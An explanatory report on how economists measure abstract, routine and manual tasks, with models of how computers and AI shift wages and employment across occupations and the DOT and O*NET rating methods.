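# Abstract tasks at work: how they vary by occupation, education and pay, and which workers automation reaches

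## Why economists began to count tasks as well as years of schooling

In labor economics, an abstract task is one that requires reasoning, problem-solving, persuasion or management, and that nobody knows how to write down as a complete set of rules. Examples include diagnosing an illness and persuading a reluctant customer to buy something. Economists distinguish abstract tasks from routine tasks, such as adding up a column of figures, and manual tasks, such as cleaning a room. This distinction helps them work out which jobs a new technology takes over, which it makes more valuable, and how pay in those jobs changes.

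Economists used to classify workers by how much schooling they had. Many still do, and this simpler method explains how American wages changed over most of the twentieth century fairly well. Economists began to look at tasks to account for the wage changes that schooling explains less well.

### Schooling against technology

These economists most wanted to explain the college wage premium, the gap in pay between workers with a college degree and workers who stopped at high school. The premium grew in the United States during the 1980s, according to *What happened to the college wage premium*, from the Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. Graduates also became more plentiful over those years, which by itself should have lowered their pay.

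The usual explanation is skill-biased technical change: technology that raises employers' demand for more-educated workers relative to less-educated ones. The account built on it divides the workforce into two groups, college and non-college, and treats the premium as the outcome of a race. New technology pushes up the demand for graduates, colleges push up the supply, and the premium rises when demand moves faster. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, set out the current version at the Jackson Hole symposium, a yearly meeting on economic policy. The economy's output Q depends on the two kinds of labor, skilled (S) and unskilled (U):

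Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b stand for how productive technology makes each group, and α for the share of work activities that goes to skilled labor. The parameter ρ governs how easily employers can replace one group with the other; economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If each group earns what its last hour of work adds to output, the premium follows directly:

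ln(wage of S / wage of U) = ln(α/(1 − α)) + ((σ − 1)/σ) ln(a/b) − (1/σ) ln(S/U)

The last term represents supply. If σ is 2, for example, a 10 percent rise in the number of graduates per non-graduate lowers graduates' relative wage by about 5 percent. The other two terms represent demand. Skill-biased technical change is a rise in α or, if σ is above 1, a rise in a/b.

Katz can explain most of the American story with this framework. High schools spread quickly from about 1910, and the pay advantage of high-school graduates and white-collar workers fell until 1960. A surge of new college graduates in the 1970s slightly reduced the college premium. Then educational progress slowed. Average schooling at age 30 rose by nearly 0.8 years per decade among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by 0.27 among those born between 1951 and 1993. In his slides, Katz compared the decades after 1980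 with the period from 1939 to 1979, and attributed about three quarters of the difference to slower growth in the supply of graduates and one quarter to faster growth in demand. Demand for graduates had been growing all along and computers sped it up somewhat, but supply stopped keeping pace.

The account has fit the data less well since then. By Katz's estimate, rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. The model also predicts a higher college wage premium in the 2020s than employers pay. Katz dates the plateau in the premium from 2015, while others date it from the early 2000s, mainly because they disagree about whether to count the slow growth in between. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025), attribute the plateau mainly to slower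 skill-biased technical change. The Minneapolis Fed article also points to demand, because the supply of graduates was growing at a similar rate in the 1980s, when the premium rose, and in the 2010s, when it did not.

More recently the premium has fallen, from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín. Their figures come from the abstract of *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If those are differences in log wages, the usual unit, graduates went from earning about 87 percent more to about 78 percent more. In the two-group accounting, the drop implies the first sustained decline in relative demand for college labor in a series that begins in 1914. The three economists link roughly 28 percent of the decline to generative AI but call their evidence noncausal, and the blogger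 who posted the abstract did not think AI was the main cause. The timing is another reason for caution. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a paper on AI and the returns to schooling and experience, reports that the premium had already stopped rising before 2022.

### Two things the account could not do

Economists can count S and U in the formula, but they cannot observe α, a or b. They infer the demand terms from the wage changes that supply does not explain, and call that remainder skill-biased technical change. Good independent evidence shows that firms and industries that bought more computers also employed more graduates. But Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, agreed with critics that the phrase "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause". It leaves open what computers do, or what people do with them, that makes educated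 workers more worth hiring.

The two-group model also cannot explain why, in many industrialized countries, employment grew in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations while the middle lost ground, a pattern economists call polarization. If technology favors the more educated group, the model only allows demand to shift from the bottom toward the top, whatever the values of α, a and b. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, noted that the model also implies that technology that makes either group more productive always raises the real earnings of both. The model has no natural way to represent a machine that lowers a person's pay by doing that person's work, because capital and labor each keep a fixed role.

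Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed that computers raise demand for educated workers by changing which tasks people do. They argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more valuable in problem-solving and complex communication, where educated workers have an advantage. They could test this without wage data. They found that American work had shifted away from rule-based tasks at every level of education, so the spread of college degrees could not be the main cause. Their model accounted for about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand toward college labor between 1970 and 1998.

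That is a large share, though it rests on occupation ratings that the authors described as imprecise. It also does not make the older account wrong. Schooling still limits how many people can do a given kind of work, and the task view has to consider the supply of workers as much as the two-group view did. Katz himself now says that the race model needs to be amended to include how occupations bundle tasks.

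### Tasks, skills and the three kinds of work

Autor complained in 2013 that loose and inconsistent definitions were already causing confusion in this literature, so this report uses a few words strictly.

Autor defines a task as a piece of work that yields some output. Skills are the capabilities that workers bring to their tasks. The difference matters because machines keep changing which tasks people with a given skill do. Airport check-in machines now print boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do. Computers also let the agents find a stranded passenger another flight much faster. The agents may have the same skills as before and still spend the day on different tasks.

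"Routine" is the term most easily misread, because its technical meaning differs from its everyday one. Autor and colleagues started from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes punched in cards. The cards fixed every step in advance, as a conventional computer program does. A task is routine if someone can write complete instructions of this kind for it. Adding a column of figures and putting files in alphabetical order are routine, and so is some physical work, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Routine tasks need not be dull, and some once took years of training.

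Washing dishes, by contrast, is dull and repetitive but not routine. The person at the sink has to notice that one pan has rice burnt into a corner, judge how hard to scrub, and keep hold of a wet glass. Hardly anyone could state the rules for this. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on such cases: "We can know more than we can tell". A dishwashing machine can work without these judgments because someone scrapes the plates and stacks them in a rack, and the machine then sprays everything alike. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues take the general point from the economist Herbert Simon that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility.

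In this literature, "manual" on its own usually means non-routine manual work, which needs physical adaptability or an unscripted response to another person. Examples are washing dishes, cleaning an office and driving a truck. Repetitive assembly uses the hands just as much, but it counts as routine.

Abstract tasks are non-routine mental work. Autor, Levy and Murnane called them nonroutine cognitive tasks and measured two kinds, analytic and interpersonal. Analytic tasks include working out why a car will not start and drafting a legal argument. Interpersonal tasks include settling a quarrel between two employees and selling a house. Economists later adopted the shorter name "abstract" for both kinds.

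Almost every job mixes routine, manual and abstract tasks. A nurse copies readings onto a chart (routine), turns a patient in bed (manual) and decides whether a change in someone's breathing is serious enough to wake a doctor (abstract). An occupation with a high abstract score involves more abstract work than other occupations do, but it may still include plenty of routine and manual work.

### Schooling required, schooling held, and what exposure means

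Educational attainment is the schooling a worker has, while educational requirement is the schooling a job needs, as judged by whoever rates the job. A barista, for example, may have a bachelor's degree even though the job doesn't require one. Autor, Levy and Murnane measured what jobs required rather than the credentials of the people in them, because average credentials can rise for decades while the work stays the same.

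The college wage premium compares workers by education, while an abstract score describes their jobs, and the two are linked through the occupations that graduates enter. *Practice Makes Perfect* describes earlier research on American workers in which the premium grew from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at age 55. Most of that growth came from graduates moving into professional, non-routine occupations where pay rises more steeply with time in the job, so part of the financial return to a degree came through the tasks it led to.

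Exposure is the degree to which a technology could perform or speed up the tasks in a job. For several reasons, it is not a forecast of job loss, though it is easy to mistake for one.

A machine may cost more than the worker it would replace. Autor recounts that Nissan used far more robots to build cars in Japan than in India, although the same robots were available in both countries. Because wages were about a tenth as high in India, people did the assembly there.

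A machine may also take over part of a job and leave the rest. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, but they couldn't check a signature or chat with a customer. Whether the job then shrinks depends on how much of the remaining work employers want, which can't be determined from exposure alone. The best-known measures of AI exposure deliberately leave this question open. *Practice Makes Perfect* notes that Felten, Raj and Seamans, for example, designed theirs not to assume either that AI replaces workers or that it makes them more productive.

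The effect may also appear in pay rather than in employment, so counting only lost jobs can miss it. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares American jobs at the 10th percentile of exposure with jobs at the 90th. In official wage statistics, the higher exposure was associated with a 4.9 percent decline in wages and no detectable change in employment.

### From written rules to learned examples

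In 2003 it was reasonable to treat "non-routine" tasks as roughly those that computers could not do. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave two examples of tasks that most adults find trivial but that could not be reduced to explicit rules: driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal check. They added that this limit held "at present". Machines now do both, but not because anyone wrote out the rules. Katz explained in his slides that older computing needed explicit, detailed instructions, whereas machine learning infers them from examples and can therefore take on work for which no instructions exist.

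Driving and reading handwriting are still non-routine by the definition above, but being non-routine no longer means a task is safe from automation. The consequences could be large for abstract tasks, since AI systems learn tasks such as writing, analysis and advice from examples. Earlier computers did the arithmetic for workers who spent their days on abstract tasks, which left them more time for the work they were paid for. AI systems can now attempt that work too. If abstract work is concentrated among educated, well-paid people, does it shelter them from automation or expose them to it?

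## Theory: when a machine raises or lowers the value of abstract work

In economic theory, whether a machine raises or lowers the value of abstract work depends on which tasks it can do and where the people it displaces go next. Economists have studied this with formal models since 2003. The first model is simple enough to solve by hand, and one change to it reverses its conclusion.

### A machine that does routine work

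Autor and colleagues imagined an economy that makes one product from routine and non-routine tasks. They left manual tasks out because computers neither replaced nor greatly helped the people who did them, so "non-routine" means abstract here. Output Q is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

L_R and L_N are the routine and abstract work that people do, and C is computer capital, all in units of effective work. β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the product's value that goes to abstract work. The formula adds C to L_R, so a unit of computer capital does exactly what a unit of routine labor does, but it adds no machine to L_N.

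The second term contains L_N but not C because a programmer cannot write down rules that people cannot state. This assumption draws on Michael Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge. Autor and colleagues knew of software that learned patterns instead of following stated rules, including neural networks, but set it aside because it had played little part in the spread of computers up to then.

Firms can buy as much computer capital as they like at a price of ρ per unit, which falls over time for reasons outside the model. (This ρ is unrelated to the substitution parameter in the formula for the college wage premium.) While computers cost more than people, firms buy none, and the routine wage w_R does not follow ρ. Once computers are cheap enough to compete, w_R equals ρ, because a firm will not pay a person more than ρ for a unit of routine work that a computer can do for ρ.

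The abstract wage takes one more step. Let θ be the amount of routine work, by people and computers together, for each unit of abstract work: θ = (L_R + C)/L_N. If each kind of work earns what its last unit adds to output, then

w_R = (1 − β) θ^(−β)

w_N = β θ^(1−β)

Dividing the second line by the first gives w_N/w_R = (β/(1 − β)) θ, so the relative wage of abstract work rises in proportion to θ. Setting w_R equal to ρ in the first line gives θ = ((1 − β)/ρ)^(1/β). A 1 percent fall in ρ therefore raises both θ and the relative wage of abstract work by 1/β percent.

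When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, until one more unit of routine work is worth only the new, lower price. Each hour of abstract work then has more routine work to draw on, so it produces more. Autor and colleagues gave the example of legal research, which improves when a computer can search the literature comprehensively.

Suppose β is 0.5 and ρ falls by 10 percent, from 0.50 to 0.45. At the old price θ is 1 and both wages are 0.50. At the new price θ is about 1.23. The routine wage is 0.45, down 10 percent, and the abstract wage is about 0.556, up 11 percent. The ratio between them has risen by 23 percent. (The 1/β rule gives 20 percent because it is exact only for very small changes.)

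Workers also move between routine and abstract work. Everyone in the model can do both, but some people are relatively better at one, and each person picks whichever pays more. Take someone who can do 0.9 units of abstract work in the time one unit of routine work takes. At the old price she earns 0.50 from routine work and could earn only 0.45 from abstract work. At the new price she would earn 0.45 from routine work and 0.50 from abstract work, so she changes jobs and earns the same as before. Someone who can do only 0.8 units of abstract work still earns more from routine work, so she stays and takes the full 10 percent pay cut. The economy uses more routine work than before, but people do less of it, because computers supply all of the increase and replace the workers who left.

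Autor and colleagues assumed that more-educated workers have the advantage in abstract tasks. If they do, a fall in computer prices will look in wage data like a rise in demand for graduates.

### The same model with the machine on the other side

The variation that follows is this report's own illustration and does not appear in the 2003 paper. Suppose a machine M can do abstract work exactly as well as people can, while routine work still needs people:

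Q = L_R^(1−β) · (L_N + M)^β

The derivation is the same with the roles of abstract and routine work exchanged, so the price of M now sets the abstract wage. When that price falls by 1 percent, the wage of routine work relative to abstract work rises by 1/(1 − β) percent. If β is 0.5 and the price falls by 10 percent, the abstract wage falls by 10 percent, the routine wage rises by 11 percent, and the ratio of abstract to routine pay falls by 19 percent. Workers near the dividing line switch from abstract tasks to routine ones.

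So abstract workers gained in the original model only because no machine could do their work. They were no more productive or educated in that model than in the reversed version.

The illustration is extreme. It assumes a machine that does every abstract task as well as a person, which is a much stronger assumption than one that does only some of them. It also has people moving back into routine work, which is hard to believe while cheap computers are available, because the routine wage could not rise above the price of those computers. Any workers who gained would have to be doing something that neither machine can do. Manual work is the obvious candidate, but the 2003 model leaves it out.

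### Manual work and the bottom of the wage ranking

In *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (2009; final version 2013), Autor and Dorn added manual work in order to explain polarization in both employment and pay. In their model, abstract workers, routine workers and computers produce goods, while manual workers alone provide services such as restaurant meals and cleaning. Highly educated people do the abstract tasks, and everyone else chooses between routine and manual work.

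When computers get cheaper, firms use them to replace routine workers, who then look for service jobs. By itself, this would push service wages down. But computers also make goods cheaper and more plentiful, and people who can afford more goods want more services to go with them. Cheaper computers don't help cleaners work faster, so the price of cleaning rises relative to the price of goods, and cleaners' wages rise with it. Autor and Dorn attribute polarization to the combination of cheaper automation and consumers' preference for variety.

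Workers shift into low-paid services if firms can swap routine workers for computers more easily than consumers can swap services for goods. But their pay depends on a separate condition. As computers become almost free, manual pay keeps up with abstract pay only if the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is no higher than 1. At exactly 1, the ratio of the two wages levels off, and below 1, manual pay rises relative to abstract pay. Above 1, consumers readily replace services with goods, such as a meal out with a frozen dinner and a better television, and manual pay falls further and further behind.

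### A machine that takes a slice of the middle

In Autor and Dorn's model, skill determines which type of task each worker does, apart from the choice between routine and manual work. Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, relaxed this restriction. They ranked all tasks from simplest to most complex and let workers with low, middle and high skills compete for them. Higher-skilled workers are relatively better at more complex tasks, so two thresholds, which can move, divide the ranking. The low-skill group does the tasks below the first threshold, the middle group those between the two, and the high-skill group those above the second.

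In the basic model, spending divides evenly across tasks, so a group's total pay is proportional to the length of line it covers. This table illustrates, with invented numbers, what happens when machines take over part of the middle of the line.

| Share of all tasks (percent) | Before | Machines arrive | Workers have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skill workers | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Middle-skill workers | 35 | 20 | 24 |
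| Low-skill workers | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Machines | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The machines first cut the middle group's share from 35 to 20. Middle-skill workers are now cheap relative to their skills, so employers give them some tasks that the other groups used to do, and both thresholds move outward. If the three groups are the same size, high-skill pay rises from 1.3 to 1.8 times middle-skill pay, and middle-skill pay falls from 1.75 to 1.4 times low-skill pay. Low-skill pay also falls relative to high-skill pay in this example, because displaced workers mostly moved into tasks that low-skill workers used to do. If they had mostly moved into high-skill workers' tasks, high-skill pay would have come under more downward pressure.

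Machines also raise total output, so workers' real pay can rise even if their share of output falls. Here output would have to grow by 46 percent to keep the middle group's real pay from falling. If it grows less, automation lowers the real pay of the people it displaces, which could not happen in the two-group model of college and non-college workers.

The equations also allow machines to start at the complex end of the line, where many abstract tasks lie, rather than in the middle. This would cut the high-skill group's share, and its members would move down into work that middle-skill people had been doing.

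### Automation, better tools and new tasks

The three-group model is a special case of the model that Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) set out in *Tasks at work*, which allows for any number of groups and several kinds of technology. They argue that economists had treated very different technologies as if they were the same. The table gives their four main cases.

| What the technology does | Example | Real wages | Labor's share of income |
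|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people better at a task they already do | A better drill | Small effects; can fall for the workers who use it | Could go either way |
| Makes machines better at a task they already do | New inventory software in place of old | Always rise | Small effect, either way |
| Moves a task from people to machines (automation) | Welding robots | Can fall for displaced workers | Always falls |
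| Creates a new task for people | Technical work on new machinery | Tend to rise for all skill groups | Tends to rise |

A better tool can lower its user's pay. Suppose a new drill doubles the number of holes a worker drills in an hour. If customers want only 20 percent more holes, the work takes 40 percent fewer hours, and drillers compete for the remaining work. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting", and to assuming that anything that helps with part of a job raises pay. In abstract work, a program that helps translators finish twice as many pages is good for their pay only if customers want a lot more translation.

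New tasks have a more reliable effect on pay. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that this is because new work creates new kinds of expertise, and employers pay a premium for expertise as long as few people have it.

Acemoglu and colleagues also model what happens when displaced workers compete for other people's jobs. When automation lowers one group's pay, employers find it worthwhile to give that group some tasks that others were doing. Those others lose pay too, and may take over some of a third group's work. The economists call these ripple effects and record them in a propagation matrix, a table with a row and a column for every group. Each entry gives the effect of a shock to one group on the pay of another, and the entries are largest between groups that compete for the same tasks. An abstract worker whose own tasks are safe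 from automation can therefore still lose pay if the people it displaces can do her job. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that automation and new tasks together account for most of the change since 1980 in pay gaps between groups of American workers.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

In all of these models, losing tasks to a machine lowers a group's relative pay. That fits poorly with the well-known pattern that followed the spread of computers. Employment shrank in occupations with a lot of routine work, but pay there did not consistently fall, and in some it rose. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by arguing that the effect on pay depends on whether the machine removes the harder or the easier parts of the job.

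Autor and Thompson define expertise as the ability to do a particular task, and pay depends on how few people have it. An earlier lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024), compared crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions. The median crossing guard earned $36,370 a year, far less than the median air traffic controller's $137,380, because almost any adult could start work as a crossing guard tomorrow.

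In the model, tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and each worker has a level of expertise on the same scale. Workers can do any task up to their level and none above it. Every occupation combines expert tasks of different difficulty with generic tasks that anyone can do and no machine can. Workers in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Automation starts with the easiest expert tasks and proceeds to harder ones.

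If an occupation's hardest task sits at 0.6 and expertise is spread evenly across the workforce, 40 percent of workers qualify. In the version Autor and Thompson simulate, half of the occupation's tasks are expert and half are generic. When automation reaches 0.3, machines do half of the expert tasks, or a quarter of the job. The same 40 percent of workers qualify, but each produces more, so pay rises. Pay keeps rising until automation reaches 0.6, when machines take over the last expert task and anyone can do what remains. Employment then jumps as newcomers arrive, and pay drops to the level of generic work. Because pay in this model peaks just before it drops, a rising wage is no evidence that a job is safe.

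In the model, each step of automation raises total output but harms the workers whose hardest task it automates. Workers above them and workers in generic jobs gain.

Lecture slides from MIT (2026) compare two versions of an occupation that loses 25 percent of its tasks. In both, each worker produces more. If the lost tasks were the expert ones, employment rises and pay stays flat or falls. Losing the inexpert tasks instead raises pay, while employment stays flat or falls. Counting the tasks that machines can do would give both versions the same score.

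### How well the expertise argument fits the data

Autor and Thompson use two clerical jobs, accounting clerk and inventory clerk, as an example. Both involved a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it. That left accounting clerks mostly with problem-solving that needed training, and inventory clerks mostly with counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

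To check whether this holds more widely, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by vocabulary. Specialists use words that other people seldom meet and that belong mainly to one subject. "Elasticity" is one, because it usually appears in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and many other subjects, so it counts for less. They scored the words in official American descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and averaged the scores for each of 303 occupations. Then they used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings across the two years and so identify which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. One task that file clerks lost, for example, was punching data onto cards.

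The expertise measure predicts pay reasonably well. In 2018, occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid roughly 36 percent (about 31 log points) more. The gap was smaller but still clear between occupations whose workers had similar schooling. The measure does worse for abstract work. Among managers, occupations with higher expertise scores paid less, apparently because official descriptions of executive jobs use vague, ordinary phrases such as "improve efficiency". In 1980, construction workers and mechanics scored well above professionals on average. Autor and Thompson argue that such errors matter less in comparisons of the same occupation over time, because the error from a description that is vague in both years largely cancels out.

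Changes in occupations over time fit the expected pattern. Where required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade, pay grew about 1.8 percent more per decade than it otherwise would have, and employment grew about 5 percent less. A higher expertise requirement raises pay but holds down employment because fewer people qualify for the job. A 10 percent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 percent more pay and 14 percent more employment, because more tasks mean more demand for the people in a job.

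These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore turned to routine tasks, which computers were removing from all sorts of jobs at once. They used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to classify every task as abstract, routine or manual, and agreed with 89 of the 100 classifications they checked by hand. The table shows shares of the number of tasks listed, regardless of how many people did them or for how long.

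| Share of listed tasks (percent) | Abstract | Routine | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use in 1977 | 33 | 50 | 16 |
| In use in 2018 | 54 | 32 | 14 |
| Removed between 1977 and 2018 | 20 | 66 | 14 |
| Added between 1977 and 2018 | 77 | 17 | 6 |

Most removed tasks were routine and most added tasks were abstract, as expected under the 2003 model. Weighting occupations by employment weakens the contrast, since abstract tasks then made up 44 percent of removals and routine tasks 46 percent. Jobs were losing abstract tasks long before generative AI, though they gained far more of them than they lost.

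For each occupation, Autor and Thompson then calculated how average expertise would have changed if every routine task from 1977 had vanished. This prediction uses only the 1977 task lists, so later changes in the occupation cannot affect it. Pay grew faster than elsewhere in occupations where the routine tasks had been the easy part, by about 5 percent per decade for each standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise. Relative pay fell at about the same rate where those tasks had been the hard part. These results are good evidence for the theory's prediction about pay, and they explain why wages in routine jobs did not all move in the same direction.

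The evidence for the employment prediction is weaker. Across all the occupations in this test, predicted changes in expertise had no detectable relation to employment. The expected relation appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations that shrank dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They explain that the model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks no machine can do, and these four fit that assumption badly. The test also leaves out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers because the AI model had labeled all their tasks routine, leaving none to average. The evidence therefore covers jobs that automation changed better than the jobs it nearly eliminated, which matter most to people worried about losing their jobs altogether.

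When average pay in an occupation falls, the data are too imprecise to show whether existing workers took a cut or less-qualified newcomers brought the average down. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because qualified people were in short supply, or because employers needed fewer clerks once software sped up the work, an alternative that Autor and Thompson accept as plausible.

An abstract task may be either the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Summarizing a long file, for example, is one of the easier parts of a senior lawyer's job, and a machine that does it leaves her more time for work that few others can do. For a paralegal, the same task may be the hardest part of the job and the main reason the employer wanted someone with training. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply this reasoning to AI and expect the same technology to make some elite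 occupations harder to enter while opening others to more people. To tell which occupations belong in which group, economists first have to measure how much abstract work each one contains.

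## Expert ratings: how an occupation gets an abstract-task score

Most measures of abstract work come from ratings that the US Department of Labor collected for another purpose. In 1939 the department published the first Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) to help public employment offices match job seekers with jobs. Its examiners went to workplaces, watched people work and followed a handbook to rate each job on scales such as training time, physical demands and temperament. The DOT eventually covered more than 12,000 jobs on 44 scales. None of the scales was designed to measure abstract tasks, so economists had to choose the closest ones.

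### Five scales out of 44

Autor and colleagues read the definitions of the scales and the examples in the examiners' handbook, checked which occupations scored high, and chose five scales for their 2003 paper.

| DOT scale | What examiners rated | Examples from the handbook | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GED-MATH (general educational development, mathematics) | The mathematics a job requires | Lowest level: adding two-digit numbers. Highest: analyzing the aerodynamics of aircraft | Abstract (analytic) |
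| DCP (direction, control and planning) | Responsibility for directing or planning an activity | Prosecuting a case in court, commanding a fishing crew | Abstract (interpersonal) |
| STS (set limits, tolerances or standards) | Working precisely to a fixed standard | Running a billing machine, checking voter lists | Routine (mental) |
| FINGDEX (finger dexterity) | Handling small objects quickly or accurately | Attaching hands to watch faces, packing eggs | Routine (physical) |
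| EYEHAND (eye-hand-foot coordination) | Moving hands and feet in response to what one sees | Driving a bus, pruning trees | Manual |

Autor and Dorn needed one number for each of the three kinds of task. They used EYEHAND alone for manual tasks, averaged STS and FINGDEX for routine tasks, and averaged GED-MATH and DCP for abstract tasks. Two jobs can therefore get the same abstract score in different ways. For example, using invented ratings out of 10, a mathematician rated 9 for mathematics and 1 for direction would score 5, and so would a supervisor rated 3 for mathematics and 7 for direction.

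DCP is an imperfect measure of interpersonal work because it covers responsibility for an activity rather than dealing with people. A salesperson who supervises nobody may persuade customers all day and still get a low DCP rating, even though Autor and colleagues count selling as an abstract task.

### From job titles to scores

To study the whole workforce, economists must attach these ratings to the census occupations, which number only about 450. Autor and colleagues used a 1971 government survey in which experts had matched each of 60,441 workers to a job in the DOT. They averaged the workers' job ratings within each of 411 census occupations, separately for men and women, who often held different jobs under the same census heading. This produced 822 sets of averages. Within a census occupation, all men therefore share one abstract score and all women share another, however much their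 work differs.

The ratings also have no natural unit. A job rated 4 for direction and planning involves more of it than a job rated 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Autor and colleagues therefore replaced the ratings with ranks. They divided American workers in 1960 into 1,120 groups by industry, sex and education, and ranked the groups by their average rating on each scale. A score of 80 for analytic tasks means a rating higher than that of about 80 percent of the 1960 workforce.

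The average score on every scale was 50 in 1960. By 1998 the average for interpersonal tasks had reached 62.2. People had moved into jobs that ranked higher on direction and planning, but they did not necessarily spend 12 percent more of their time on those tasks.

### Routine task intensity

Many papers combine the three scores into one number, routine task intensity (RTI). Autor and Dorn defined it as

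RTI = ln R − ln M − ln A

where R, M and A are an occupation's routine, manual and abstract scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores in this table are invented.

| Occupation | Abstract (A) | Routine (R) | Manual (M) | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Manager | 7 | 3 | 1 | −0.85 |
| Waiter | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.69 |

The clerk's RTI is ln 7 − ln 1 − ln 2, or about 1.25, which is high because the job is mostly routine. The manager and the waiter both have a low RTI, the manager because the job is heavily abstract and the waiter because the job is heavily manual, though hardly abstract. A low RTI therefore doesn't show that a job is abstract, and abstract work has to be measured by A alone.

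The formula also treats ratings as amounts, although they have no natural unit. If the examiners had given the waiter's manual work a 6 instead of a 4, the waiter would still rank first of the three on manual work, but the waiter's RTI would fall to about −1.10, below the manager's. Researchers also have to replace any score of zero with a small positive number, because zero has no logarithm, and the resulting RTI depends on the number they pick.

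### The scales in O*NET

In 1998 the Labor Department replaced the DOT with the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), an online database. Many of its ratings come from questionnaires that workers fill in about their own jobs, rather than from visiting examiners. Autor reports that by 2009 O*NET rated roughly 1,000 occupations on 400 scales.

Acemoglu and Autor chose 16 of the O*NET scales to measure five kinds of task, and Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019), in *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content*, list them all. Six are for abstract tasks:

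- Analytic: thinking creatively, analyzing data or information, and interpreting the meaning of information for others.
- Interpersonal: coaching and developing others, guiding and motivating subordinates, and maintaining relationships with people.

For each kind of task, Acemoglu and Autor added up respondents' ratings of how important these activities were. They then standardized the totals so that the average was 0 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, was 1. An occupation with an analytic score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. These indices have since become standard, according to *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019), a study of how work varies between countries.

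Unlike GED-MATH, none of the six scales measures mathematics or schooling. An occupation also gets some credit on the three interpersonal scales for dealing with people outside a chain of command, though two of them still measure developing or directing others.

### Counting tasks instead of rating jobs

An abstract score of 7 out of 10 does not mean that someone spends 70 percent of the week on abstract tasks. Converting the scores into percentages doesn't produce shares of time either. Autor and colleagues standardized all five DOT scales to have the same average, added the two routine scores in each industry and divided by the total of all five. The average "routine task share" was 40 percent because two of the five scales were routine. A third routine scale would have raised it to about 50 percent without any change in anyone's work.

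Mihaylov and Tijdens calculated actual shares by counting tasks. They used ISCO-08, an international classification of occupations that the International Labour Organization publishes with a short list of tasks for each occupation. Each list has 2 to 14 tasks, with an average of 7.6. The one for legislators includes making laws, attending community meetings and negotiating with interest groups. They sorted 3,264 tasks from 427 occupations.

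For each task they asked up to three questions:

1. Can any existing computer technology, including software and industrial machinery, do it? If so, it is routine.
2. Does it need mainly mental or manual skills?
3. If it is non-routine and mental, does it need analytic or interpersonal skills?

The expert raters judged each task in context rather than by its verb. For example, an optometrist who examines a patient's eyes is doing an analytic task, while a mechanic who examines machine parts for wear is doing a manual one. Examining logs to decide how to cut them is routine because laser scanners can do it.

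About 13 percent of the tasks combined different kinds of work, such as designing and repairing elevators, and Mihaylov and Tijdens put each of these in two categories. An occupation's share for a category is the number of its tasks in that category divided by the total number of category assignments for its tasks. Pawnbrokers, for example, have five tasks. All five are routine and one is also analytic, which makes six assignments, so their work is 83 percent routine (5/6) and 17 percent analytic (1/6). An occupation's abstract share is the sum of its analytic and interpersonal shares.

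These are shares of the tasks listed, not of working time, so a task that takes most of the day counts the same as one that comes up twice a year. The shares also depend on how the list is worded. "Researching, designing and developing" counts as one analytic task, but would have counted as three if the organization had listed each activity separately.

The first question also makes "routine" broader than it was in 2003, when it meant work for which someone could write complete instructions. Mihaylov and Tijdens counted translating documents and writing business letters as routine because machines could already do them, and driving as non-routine because people still did it in 2019. With this method, better machines lower an occupation's abstract share even if its workers do the same tasks as before.

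### Sorting errors

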